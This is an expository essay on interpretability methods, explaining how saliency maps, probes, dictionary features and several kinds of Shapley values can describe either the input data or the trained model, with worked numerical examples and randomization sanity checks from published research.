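# Telling explanations of the data apart from explanations of the model

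## What an explanation can be about: the input, the dataset or the network

An explanation of a neural network is a picture, a set of scores, a label or a piece of text that people use to understand why the network gave its output. The field that makes and tests these explanations is called interpretability or explainable AI. For example, a network might correctly label a photograph of a junco, a small grey bird, and an explanation program might then return a heat map that is brightest along the bird's outline. An edge detector, an old image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness, would draw much the same outline without any access to the network. The heat map alone therefore doesn't show that the network identified the bird by its shape, though most people would read it that way. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared heat maps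 with the output of an edge detector and found them strikingly similar for some widely used heat-map methods.

The outline is consistent with two statements, that the photograph contains a bird-shaped edge and that the network's output depended on that edge. The first is an explanation of the data. It describes an input, or regularities in a dataset, and someone could make it without access to the network. The second is an explanation of the model. It describes how this trained network produces its outputs, and it should change if the network's decision process changes while the data stay fixed.

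### Networks, and the explanations people make of them

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. People choose its architecture, which is the number and type of its layers and how they connect. To set the weights, a training program repeatedly runs the network on examples, compares its outputs with the desired ones, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. Nobody writes down the resulting procedure. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

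When a trained network processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, and passes it on. An activation depends on both the network's weights, which stay the same for every input, and the input itself. Whatever a researcher finds in an activation may therefore come from the network or from the input.

A saliency map, or feature attribution, scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. The heat map of the junco is one, with a score for every pixel. For a text, each word gets a score. The simplest method uses the gradient, which is how much the network's score for "junco" would change if a pixel changed very slightly.

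A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from a network's activations. A researcher runs labelled inputs (say, sentences in the past or present tense) through the network, records the activations at one layer, and trains the classifier to predict the label from them. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method and its shortcomings. Probing remains in use, partly because it takes little compute; *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives plain logistic regression as a typical probe. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but does not show that the network uses it.

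Dictionary features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct the first network's activations from a large learned dictionary, with a penalty for using more than a few entries at once. Each feature is one dictionary entry, made up of a direction in the space of activations and the inputs that activate it. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that training rewards only good reconstruction, so it doesn't require the entries to be readable. A person or a language model names the feature afterwards, for instance "Texas", by looking at the inputs that activate it and noting what they share.

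A language model can also write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Sharkey and colleagues note that this text makes no direct use of the model's internals, though it reads like an account of how the model reached the answer. In a newer method, a language model called a verbalizer receives another model's activations and describes them in words.

### Five things an explanation may reflect

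An explanation can reflect the structure of the particular input, regularities in the dataset, the network's architecture before training, the decision process the network learned, or the prior knowledge of the person or system writing the explanation. It usually reflects several of these at once.

The junco's outline is structure in the input. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) give an example of a regularity of the dataset in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. They used health records of 25,535 Americans to train a simple model that uses age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference to predict death within five years. They left out body mass index, but one standard way of dividing credit among features still gave it a share, because it correlates with features that the model does use. This result is informative about American bodies but wrong as a description of the model,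 which never received that number.

The architecture matters because it can make an explanation look sensible before the network has learned anything. Adebayo and colleagues cite work in which networks with random weights produce useful representations of images just from the way their layers connect, and an explanation may pick these up. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scan study that found signs of social emotion in a dead fish, collected reports that saliency maps, probes and sparse autoencoders can all return plausible explanations of random networks.

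Most users want an explanation of the learned decision process. Šekrst and Geld describe a case where researchers had good grounds for thinking they had found a piece of it. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model from Anthropic, for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature associated with Texas became active before the answer "Austin". At that point, the idea that the model used Texas as an intermediate step was still a hypothesis. The researchers then suppressed the Texas feature and substituted one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas feature had played no part in the answer, the swap should not have changed it.

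Whoever puts a finding into words brings prior knowledge to it. Sharkey and colleagues warn that people who name a network's components may project their own understanding onto a model that works with unfamiliar concepts. They cite an image network that identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Someone who knows what fish look like and sees only the images the network labelled "fish" would probably write that it detects fins and scales. Language models also bring a lot of prior knowledge to the explanations they write. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argued that the way developers train them favours self-explanations that sound right over ones that report the model's actual reasoning.

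### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the process that produced the output, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insisted on the distinction because papers in the field kept conflating them. They also argued that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Human ratings therefore measure plausibility.

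An explanation can be useful without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights random content words in a text when the model's output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would do better at their task with this system because they would trust the answers that come with sensible-looking highlights, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) accordingly treats utility as a separate quality from faithfulness and plausibility.

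A numerical score can also reward plausibility. Saliency maps on images are commonly graded by how well they cover the object that people have marked as relevant. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) object in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* that this rewards maps for highlighting the "correct" region whether or not the model used it. An edge detector could score quite well on such a test without using the model at all.

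Suppose the map for the junco had highlighted the branch instead of the bird. Either the network relies on the branch and the map is right, or the network is sound and the method is faulty. A viewer cannot tell which, as Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on testing explanations. A map that highlights the bird is ambiguous too. The network and the method may both be sound, or the network may be flawed and the method may hide the flaw. The second case is more serious because the map then strengthens trust in a network that does not deserve it.

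Faithfulness is still a matter of degree. An explanation loses something because it simplifies, and Jacovi and Goldberg doubted that a strictly faithful one would ever be found. They asked researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task or range of inputs. Five years later, Dembinsky and colleagues still found many studies that relied on a few good-looking examples.

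### Why "data or model" is not a clean split

A network learns its decision process from data, so a correct explanation of the network will mention regularities in the data. For example, a correct explanation of the fish classifier must mention fingers, which are common in the photographs because people like to pose with their catch. But "fish photographs often contain fingers" and "this network's fish score rises when fingers are in the picture" are different claims. Anyone can check the first by looking through the photographs. The second could be false even if the photographs were the same, because another network might learn from them to rely on fins.

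*Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) accepts properties of the training data as one legitimate explanation of why a model behaves as it does, but not of how the model implements the behaviour. Data also limit where an explanation holds. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), even a mechanistic explanation, which names the internal variables at work and tests them by intervention, is always relative to a behaviour and a distribution of examples. For instance, the explanation "it goes by the fingers" may be true for holiday snapshots and false for underwater photographs.

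We should therefore judge an explanation by whether it would have been different if the network had learned something else, not by whether it mentions the data.

### Changing one thing at a time

A working test of whether an explanation is about the data or the model is to change each in turn while holding the other fixed, and see which change alters the explanation. "Data" here means the inputs or the collection of texts used to compute the explanation, not the training data, because retraining on new data would also change the model.

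| | It moves when the data change (same model) | It stays put when the data change (same model) |
|---|---|---|
| It moves when the model changes (same data) | Depends on both: a candidate explanation of how this model treats this input | Depends on the model alone: a candidate explanation of the model in general |
| It stays put when the model changes (same data) | An explanation of the data. Example: an outline that follows the junco from photograph to photograph and is the same for every classifier | Depends on neither: it comes from the method or from the writer's prior knowledge |

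In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) changed the model while keeping the data fixed. They pasted cut-out objects of ten kinds into photographs of ten kinds of scene, making 100,000 images, and trained two networks on them, one to name the object and one to name the scene. To check that the networks worked differently, they removed the objects. The object network's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, about what guessing would give, while the scene network's rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. For a picture of a bird in a corn field, a saliency map for the object network should therefore put clearly more weight on the bird than a map for the scene network does. A method that returns the same map for both has described the picture rather than the network. Rawal and colleagues have since turned both halves of the criterion into general principles, that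 an explanation should depend on the model and that an explanation of a single decision should depend on the input.

The condition "of a single decision" matters because the right cell of the table depends on the claim. A label for a component of the network is a general claim, so it should still hold when the texts change. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in BERT, an early language model. Among questions from the website Quora, these were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they were about historical events, or perhaps just began with a date. In novels, they followed a third pattern. The network was the same each time, so "this neuron detects song titles" was largely a statement about Quora. Sparse autoencoders have not removed the problem. Sharkey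 and colleagues report that the features an autoencoder finds depend on the dataset used to train it.

Movement also comes in degrees, which a model with two inputs makes plain. Let

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

The gradient explanation is the pair (w₁, w₂), which changes with the weights but is the same for every input. Several popular methods in effect multiply the gradient by the input, giving (w₁x₁, w₂x₂), which depends on both the weights and the input. If x₁ is zero, as for a black pixel, its score is zero for any w₁. On a mostly black picture, the map will therefore keep roughly the shape of the figure under almost any weights. Such an explanation changes with the model, but its appearance comes mostly from the input.

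The criterion has other gaps. Two networks can have different weights but work in the same way, and a faithful explanation should then stay the same. This is why Yang and Kim's accuracy check matters. If every network in the comparison has the same architecture, an explanation that reflects only the architecture will look like an explanation of the data. An unstable method gives a different explanation whenever anything changes. If an explanation stays the same when the decision process changes, that is strong evidence that it does not explain the model, but an explanation that does change must still meet other requirements.

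### Who the confusion harms

An auditor who wants to know whether a network relies on a shortcut needs an explanation of the model. If an auditor of the fish classifier were given a map that traces the edges in a photograph, they would see an outlined fish and might well approve a network that relies on fingers. Sometimes people mislead auditors deliberately. Rawal and colleagues describe "fairwashing", in which someone produces explanations to certify that a protected attribute such as race did not affect a prediction that it in fact determined. Written explanations can also mislead regulators. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who has read that verbalizers reveal a model's "true thoughts" will treat a description as testimony and the lack of one as exoneration.

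A faithful explanation of a model can mislead a scientist who wants to learn about the data. Chen and colleagues consider a biologist who trains a model only to find out which genes affect how leukaemia patients respond to a drug. Many models may fit the measurements about equally well, and some of them pick one gene from a correlated group and give the others no weight. A faithful explanation of such a model would assign those others zero, and a biologist who took the zeros for a finding about leukaemia would drop genes that deserve further tests.

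## Deciding whether the question concerns the data or the model

An auditor checking a model wants to know which inputs would change its output, while a biologist using one to study a disease wants to know what is associated with the outcome in the world. They need to know which question they are asking before they pick a method, because the Shapley value, one of the most common ways of scoring features, can be used for either, depending on how the software handles absent features.

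### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley proposed Shapley values in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. When Shapley values are used to explain a model's output, the players are the input features, and the proceeds are the difference between the model's output for one input x and its average output.

The calculation starts from a function v(S), the output to expect when only the features in the set S are known. With no features known, v is the average output. With all of them known, v is the actual output f(x). Now reveal the features one at a time in some order, and note how much v changes when feature i arrives. The Shapley value of feature i is the average of that change over all possible orders:

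φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where n is the number of features and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. With two features there are only two orders, so

φ₁ = ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1,2}) − v({2})].

The values add up to f(x) minus the average output. Shapley's rule is also the only one that meets certain reasonable conditions, such as giving nothing to a player who never adds anything. People often cite this uniqueness as a reason to trust the scores. But Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) pointed out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that the conditions apply to the game v, not the model f. There are several ways to turn a model into a game, and they give very different results.

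### Two ways to leave a feature out

A model needs a number in every input slot, so to compute v(S), the software has to fill the slots outside S with possible values and average the model's output over them.

The observational (or conditional) method fills in the features outside S, the set of known features, with values that usually accompany the known ones, so v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. The interventional (or marginal) method draws those values from the data without regard to the known ones, which breaks any correlation between the two groups of features.

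Take the model f(x) = x₁, which has two inputs but ignores x₂. Let both features be standard normal with a correlation of 0.8, and let the input be x₁ = x₂ = 1.

| Features known | v, observational | v, interventional |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0.8 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The methods differ only in the third row. Given x₂ = 1, the expected value of x₁ is about 0.8, and the observational method uses that expectation. Its Shapley values are φ₁ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.8) = 0.6 and φ₂ = ½(0.8 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.4, so it gives 40% of the credit to x₂, which the model does not use. The interventional values are φ₁ = 1 and φ₂ = 0.

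Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) used a similar example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* to argue that the interventional method is the right one for explaining an algorithm. They distinguish a person's real features from the numbers entered into the program. The real features may affect each other in ways nobody understands. The entered numbers cause the output by construction, and anyone can change one while leaving the rest alone. The developers of SHAP, the software that made Shapley values popular in machine learning, had defined its scores observationally and used the interventional average only as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues thought the approximation was correct and the definition was wrong, and they wanted to stop other researchers from trying to improve the software by making it match the definition.

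Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem on real data. They trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients, and it used three of the ten available features. The observational method still gave non-zero scores to the other seven. They warned that in a fairness analysis, someone could wrongly conclude from such scores that a model is sensitive to a forbidden feature.

This matters for newer auditing methods that use Shapley values as input. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) trains a classifier to predict a person's protected attribute, such as gender, from the Shapley values of a model's decision about them. If the classifier beats chance, the model is treating the groups differently, even if both groups get the same share of favourable outcomes. Suppose x₂ in the example above encoded the protected attribute. Its observational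 Shapley value is 0.4x₂ for every input, so the classifier could recover the attribute from the Shapley values of a model that doesn't use it. With interventional values, the classifier could beat chance only if x₁ were a proxy for the attribute, which is one of the things the audit is meant to detect.

Observational values are also hard to compute, because they require estimating how every group of features depends on every other. Sundararajan and Najmi showed what happens when the software just looks up matching records. If every patient has a unique value for each feature, any one feature identifies the patient, so whichever feature comes first gets all the credit. Averaging over the orders then gives every feature the same score. In their diabetes data, adding a tiny amount of noise would have given sex and body mass index identical scores. In practice, people fit a statistical model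 of the data instead, and the explanation then depends on that model too.

Researchers still disagree about whether observational or interventional Shapley values are the default. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the observational version as standard. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) adopts the interventional version and notes that the most commonly used packages do too. According to *Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer* (2025), the popular package shap mainly estimates interventional values, while the package shapr estimates observational ones. Two people could therefore report different quantities for the same prediction and call both "Shapley values".

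### Loans and leukaemia

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argued that Shapley values fail in general as measures of importance. Chen and colleagues took the milder view that both methods are meaningful and that the choice between them depends on whether the user wants to be "true to the model" or "true to the data". They tried each method on a case meant to suit it.

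In the first case, a bank refuses someone a loan. The applicant wants to know what to change, so the explanation has to describe the bank's model. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a lending website, to predict who would default. They ranked each applicant's features twice, by interventional and by observational Shapley values, then followed each ranking and set up to ten features, one after another, to their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking.

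I think this result is less informative than it looks, because it nearly follows from the definition.

For a linear model, the interventional value of a feature is its weight times its distance from the average, βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), which is exactly how much the score moves when someone sets the feature to its average. The experiment does show what an applicant would lose by following observational values, since some of that advice would concern features that barely affect the bank's score. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) caution in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that even good advice of this kind is only about the score, so a change that improves the prediction does not necessarily make the applicant more likely to repay.

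The second case was the biologist's search for genes that affect the response to a leukaemia drug. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes, picked 40 at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They trained a Lasso model, a linear model that tends to keep only one gene from a correlated group. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes at every position in the list, because it also gave credit to genes the model had dropped. They had to simulate the response to know which genes affected it, but this made the biology in the test unusually simple.

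A scientist can get a similar benefit by changing the model. When Chen and colleagues used an Elastic Net, which spreads its weights over correlated features, the interventional values also spread credit across those features. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) makes the same distinction as Chen and colleagues, saying that the observational version is relevant when the question is which features carry information rather than what happens when someone intervenes on them.

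Observational values also have one use in auditing. If a bank leaves a sensitive feature out of its model, the model may still depend on it through correlated features, and a high observational score for the missing feature would suggest this. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a plain correlation analysis could also detect the dependence.

### Inputs that cannot occur

The main objection to interventional values is that they query the model on unrealistic inputs. In the example with correlation 0.8, the method holds x₂ at 1 and draws x₁ freely, so it sometimes draws x₁ = −2. That is almost five standard deviations below the average x₁ for inputs with x₂ = 1. The formula f(x) = x₁ still gives a sensible answer there, but a network trained only on realistic pairs might return anything. *shapr* (2025) gives this as one reason why interventional values mislead when features depend strongly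 on each other. Tests that remove parts of an input have the same problem.

How serious this is depends on whether behaviour on impossible inputs counts as part of the model. Suppose two yes-or-no features are always equal, as in the example of Janzing and colleagues. One model returns x₁ and another returns x₂. When both features are 1, the observational method gives each feature ¼ under either model, so it does not distinguish the models. The interventional method gives ½ to the feature the model uses and 0 to the other. It therefore passes the basic test for an explanation of the model, although the two models agree on every input that will ever occur.

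This makes manipulation possible. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) altered models only in regions with very little data and found that the interventional values changed. As a compromise, the paper proposes averaging only over plausible inputs. The resulting scores resisted the manipulation and stayed fairly close to the original interventional values, but lost some causal accuracy.

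### Causal Shapley values

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) proposed a third option in *Causal Shapley Values*. They define v(S) as the expected output after someone sets the features in S in the real world, which may change the other features. If x₂ is a cause of x₁, then setting x₂ to 1 raises x₁ to 0.8 on average, and the values for f(x) = x₁ are 0.6 and 0.4, as in the observational case. If x₁ causes x₂, or if something else causes both, setting x₂ does not change x₁ and the values are 1 and 0. The values differ because the causal structure differs, even though the data and the model are the same in all these cases.

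The main example from Heskes and colleagues is a model that predicts bicycle rentals from the temperature and ignores the season. For two days at 13 °C, one in autumn and one in winter, the interventional values are identical. Heskes and colleagues find this unnatural, because 13 °C is warm for winter and cool for autumn, and people asked for an explanation usually compare what happened with what is normal. They would give the season some credit, since it affects the temperature.

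Crediting the season when the model ignores it is reasonable if the question is why rentals are likely to be high today, but it would mislead someone who wants to know whether the model uses the season. The method can split each value into a direct effect and an indirect effect that passes through other features. The direct effect is always zero for a feature the model ignores, so an auditor could use it alone. Computing the indirect effect requires a causal diagram, and the data are usually not enough to determine one.

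### Suppressor variables

So far, the problem has been explanations that assign importance to features the model ignores. A model can also rely on a feature that has no association with the target.

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) give a medical example in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*. A substance in the blood indicates a disease, but its normal level differs between men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. A good model will use the patient's sex to subtract the normal level. A doctor who sees that sex influenced the diagnosis might wrongly conclude that sex is a risk factor.

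Let s be the signal that the model should predict and d an unrelated disturbance. The model receives x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d. It can recover the target perfectly by computing f(x) = x₁ − x₂ = s. x₂ alone carries no information about s, but the model can use it to remove the disturbance from x₁. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

Let s and d be independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and take an input with s = 1 and d = 2, so that x₁ = 3, x₂ = 2 and the output is 1. The interventional values are 3 and −2, each weight times its feature. The expected output is 1.5 given only x₁ = 3, because on average half of the reading is signal, and 0 given only x₂ = 2. The observational values are therefore φ₁ = ½(1.5) + ½(1 − 0) = 1.25 and φ₂ = ½(0) + ½(1 − 1.5) = −0.25.

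The method that is "true to the data" also gives x₂ a non-zero score because x₂ becomes informative once x₁ is known. A reading of 3 suggests a strong signal, but learning that the disturbance was 2 lowers that estimate. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived formulas showing that both kinds of Shapley value give a suppressor such as x₂ a non-zero score whenever the features' noise is correlated. They also showed that a suppressor can have more than twice the weight of the feature that carries the signal.

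Martin and Haufe (2026) show in *cc-Shapley* how easily people could misread such scores. In their example, a doctor tests a patient's blood sugar for diabetes after the patient has eaten breakfast. Carbohydrates raise the reading, so a high reading after a big breakfast is weaker evidence of diabetes. The observational Shapley value for carbohydrates is therefore negative when intake is high, and a careless reader would conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

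### What "important" should mean

Haufe and colleagues think an explanation method should call a feature important only if the feature has a statistical association with the target, a requirement they name the statistical association property. They argue from how people use explanations. A doctor checks whether the highlighted features make medical sense, a scientist looks for new risk factors, and a hospital looks for something to treat. All three assume that an important feature is associated with the outcome, but a suppressor isn't.

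One objection is that an auditor needs to know that the model uses x₂, whatever its relation to the target. If a rule forbids a model from using a patient's sex, a score of zero for sex would hide a violation. Haufe and colleagues accept part of this. They agree that a developer who wants to drop unused features has a legitimate need to find every feature the model uses, and that no single explanation can serve every purpose. But they also question what "using a feature" means here, since the output in the example is exactly s, which is independent of x₂.

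Each side is right about a different change. If only the input x₂ is raised from 2 to 3, the output drops from 1 to 0. If the disturbance rises from 2 to 3, both inputs rise together and the output stays at 1. The first change concerns only the program, while the second also concerns how its inputs usually vary together.

Several methods do give suppressors a score of zero. One of them, called Pattern, measures how strongly each feature varies together with the model's output across the dataset. Martin and Haufe's cc-Shapley asks how much a feature tells us about the target when someone sets the other features by intervention. Here is how the methods compare on the example:

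| Method | x₁ | x₂ | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional Shapley | 3 | −2 | The model and samples of the features |
| Observational Shapley | 1.25 | −0.25 | The model and the features' joint distribution |
| Causal Shapley, if x₂ causes x₁ | 2 | −1 | The model and a causal diagram |
| cc-Shapley | 1.25 | 0 | The target and a causal diagram, but not the model |
| Pattern | 1 | 0 | The model and the features' covariances |

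The cc-Shapley formula uses the target where the other Shapley formulas use the model's output. It would give the same scores for any model trained on these data, so it explains the data. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) make this distinction in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*. Their method, PatternLocal, extends Pattern to non-linear models by fitting a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input and then relating the features to that simple model's output. They chose this output over the true label because using the label "would explain the task, not the model".

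PatternLocal did better than the established methods on images in which the researchers had hidden known shapes among correlated noise. The benchmark counts only the shape's pixels as correct, so a method would score lower for accurately reporting that a network uses background pixels to cancel noise. The result is therefore stronger evidence that PatternLocal finds informative pixels than that it describes the network.

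The statistical association property also handles interactions poorly. Suppose the target is whether two coin tosses differ. Neither toss alone is associated with the target, but together they determine it. Neither toss could be called important under a strict reading of the property. Martin and Haufe recognise that looking at features one at a time is not enough, so they designed a method that takes the other features into account.

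It seems best for an auditor to start with interventional values and then ask what the model does with each feature it uses. Haufe and colleagues describe a hiring model with a non-zero weight on a protected attribute. The model might be using the attribute to predict performance or removing its influence from another feature, such as a biased test score. Pattern can help distinguish these two cases. If the model in the example subtracted only half of x₂, its output would be s + ½d, and the Pattern score for x₂ would rise from 0 to ½ because the output would still contain some of the disturbance.

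The distinction affects what the auditor should do next. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) discuss it using watermarks on photographs. If a watermark appears mostly on pictures of dogs, it is a shortcut, and a model that relies on it may fail on new pictures. A watermark that is equally common on all pictures can be a suppressor, which a model may use to better detect the animal underneath. Removing a suppressor can make the model worse. If the auditor in the medical example made the developers delete the patient's sex and retrain, the best remaining linear model would be ½x₁ = ½(s + d). It would be less accurate, and its output would now differ between men and women with the same state of health.

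## Randomizing weights and labels to test saliency maps

An image network has millions of weights, so nobody can compare an explanation directly with the model, as they could for a formula such as f(x) = x₁ − x₂. Researchers can instead destroy what the network has learned, run the same explanation method again on the same picture, and see whether the saliency map changes. Adebayo and colleagues built two tests on this idea. One replaces the trained weights with random numbers, and the other trains a second network on shuffled labels.

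### The two tests

The weight test starts with a trained network, a picture, and the map that a saliency method produces for them. Researchers replace the weights of the last layer with small random numbers, compute the map again, and measure how similar it is to the original. They then repeat this for each layer below until the whole network is random. In another version, they randomize a single layer and leave the rest as trained.

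Adebayo and colleagues ran this test in 17 steps, from top to bottom, on Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet photographs. They also used two small networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small pictures of clothes (Fashion MNIST). One was convolutional, meaning it slid small filters across the picture, so each filter response depended on one patch. The other was fully connected, so every neuron in its first layer received the whole picture.

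"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" measures the similarity between maps in four ways. Two are Spearman rank correlations, which compare how the maps rank pixels by importance, one using the signs of the scores and the other ignoring them. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the maps patch by patch, and the fourth compares the directions of their edges. All four measures were near zero between real maps and pure noise.

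The label test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" shuffles the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7, and trains a new network until it gets more than 95% of these labels right. This network can only memorize the labels, so it does no better than guessing on new pictures. The test then compares its saliency maps with those of a properly trained network on the same pictures. The paper argues that if an explanation of CT scans stayed the same after the network was trained on random diagnoses, it could not have explained how the scans relate to the correct diagnoses.

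| Method | How it computes the map | With random weights | With shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the class score with respect to each pixel | Changes | Changes |
| Grad-CAM | Sum of the last convolutional layer's channels, each weighted by its average gradient | Changes | Changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Gradient × input | Gradient times pixel value | Signs change, outline stays | Signs change, outline stays |
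| Integrated gradients | Gradient averaged on the way from a black picture to the real one, times pixel value | Signs change, outline stays | Signs change, outline stays |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values set to zero at each layer on the way back | Hardly changes | Changes, but still covers most of the digit |

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed the tests run by Adebayo and colleagues. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. In one example, the network estimated a child's age from an X-ray of the bones. Guided backpropagation produced virtually the same clean picture of the bones for the trained network and for one with completely random weights.

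The two methods in the middle of the table are harder to judge. In their maps for the photograph of the junco, a viewer could still make out the bird after many layers of Inception v3 had been randomized. The rank correlation also stayed high when signs were ignored, but with signs included it dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

### Maps that multiply by the input

The outline remains visible in those two methods because both multiply gradients by the pixel values, so every black pixel stays at zero whatever the weights are. Adebayo and colleagues checked this by multiplying a picture by random numbers instead of a gradient, and the picture's structure dominated the result.

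This also affects the similarity measure, as Sundararajan and Taly (2018) objected in *A Note About*, a reply to an earlier workshop paper from the same group. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. Ignoring the signs makes all these pixels tie for last place in both maps, which raises the rank correlation. Two lists of random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if half the entries in each are set to zero in the same places.

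Sundararajan and Taly repeated the test with integrated gradients, excluding the black pixels. The correlation fell to about 0.4 once the output layer was random. It went no lower because the map of a random network is roughly each pixel's brightness times a random number, and two such maps have an average correlation of 0.42. When they kept the signs of the attributions, the correlation fell to zero even with the black pixels included.

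So the numbers in an integrated gradients map do depend on the weights, but a user may not be able to tell. Someone looking at a heat map that shows only the size of each score will see a bird whether the weights are trained or randomized. Sundararajan and Taly agreed that people need better ways to display these maps, and suggested showing positive and negative scores separately.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, recommended computing each map with and without multiplying by the input. For an Inception network, integrated gradients without the multiplication looked random from the third randomized layer on, and its SSIM with the original map was about half that of the usual version. They also tested BERT on sentences with a positive or negative tone. Both versions changed completely there, so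 a method can fail the test on photographs and pass it on text. This is because a word enters BERT as a long list of numbers with no visible shape, and the software adds up the scores over that list to get one score per word, which mostly cancels out the effect of the multiplication.

### Edges without training

A convolutional network can produce an edge map even if no multiplication by the input is involved. Adebayo and colleagues showed this for a very simple network, which slides one 3 × 3 filter w over a picture, sets negative responses to zero, and adds up the rest. The gradient for the pixel at position (i, j) is

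Σ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ wₖₗ,

where k and l each run from −1 to 1, and a is 1 where the filter's response is zero or more and 0 where it is negative. The brightness of the picture enters only through this pattern of ones and zeros. In an evenly lit region the pattern is the same everywhere, so every pixel gets the same gradient. Near an edge the pattern can change, and the gradient changes with it.

Suppose a row of pixels has brightness 1 on the left and 5 on the right, and a filter computes twice the left neighbour minus the right neighbour. Its response is 1 in the dark part and 5 in the bright part, but 2 × 1 − 5 = −3 at the two pixels next to the edge, where the network sets it to zero. The gradient is then 1 for every pixel except the four nearest the edge, where it is −1, −1, 2 and 2. A different filter would give different numbers, or no edge if its response never turned negative, but the edge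 can appear even when the filter is untrained.

This simple network adds its responses with equal weight. If it had many filters and weighted each response by a random positive or negative number, the contributions would tend to cancel and the gradient would look like noise. That difference helps explain why the plain gradient passes the test on larger networks while guided backpropagation fails.

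### How guided backpropagation redraws the picture

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) proves that guided backpropagation approximately returns the input picture when the network's weights are random. The proof is for a network with one layer of many random filters, followed by an output layer with random weights.

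Consider one patch y of the picture. A filter w is active on it if w·y > 0. The plain gradient for the patch is the sum of the active filters, each multiplied by its weight v in the output layer. Since v is negative as often as positive, the sum averages out to zero and only noise is left. Guided backpropagation throws away the negative values of v, so it adds up active filters with positive weights only. These filters are random, but they all point to the same side as y. Their components in other directions cancel, and the component along y remains:

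E[w · 1(w·y > 0)] = (c/√2π) · y/|y|,

where c is the standard deviation of the random weights. Each patch thus returns a rescaled copy of itself, and the copies together make up the picture. The class plays no part in this, so the map is the same for "junco" as for "teapot".

The number of filters needed for a good copy grows with the size of the patch. For 3 × 3 patches in three colours, about a thousand filters are enough to keep the error below 0.1. In a fully connected network, the patch is the entire picture. Nie and colleagues gave such a network 70,000 hidden neurons for pictures of just 64 × 64 pixels, and it still produced a worse copy than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

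In a trained network, the learned filters don't respond to some patches, such as those without edges, so those patches disappear from the map. The cleaned-up picture that remains looks even more like an explanation. Nie and colleagues tested this on VGG-16, another ImageNet network. They altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same. Giving the final, fully connected layers random weights also hardly changed the guided backpropagation map. So that map depends on the learned convolutional filters but barely on the layers that choose between classes.

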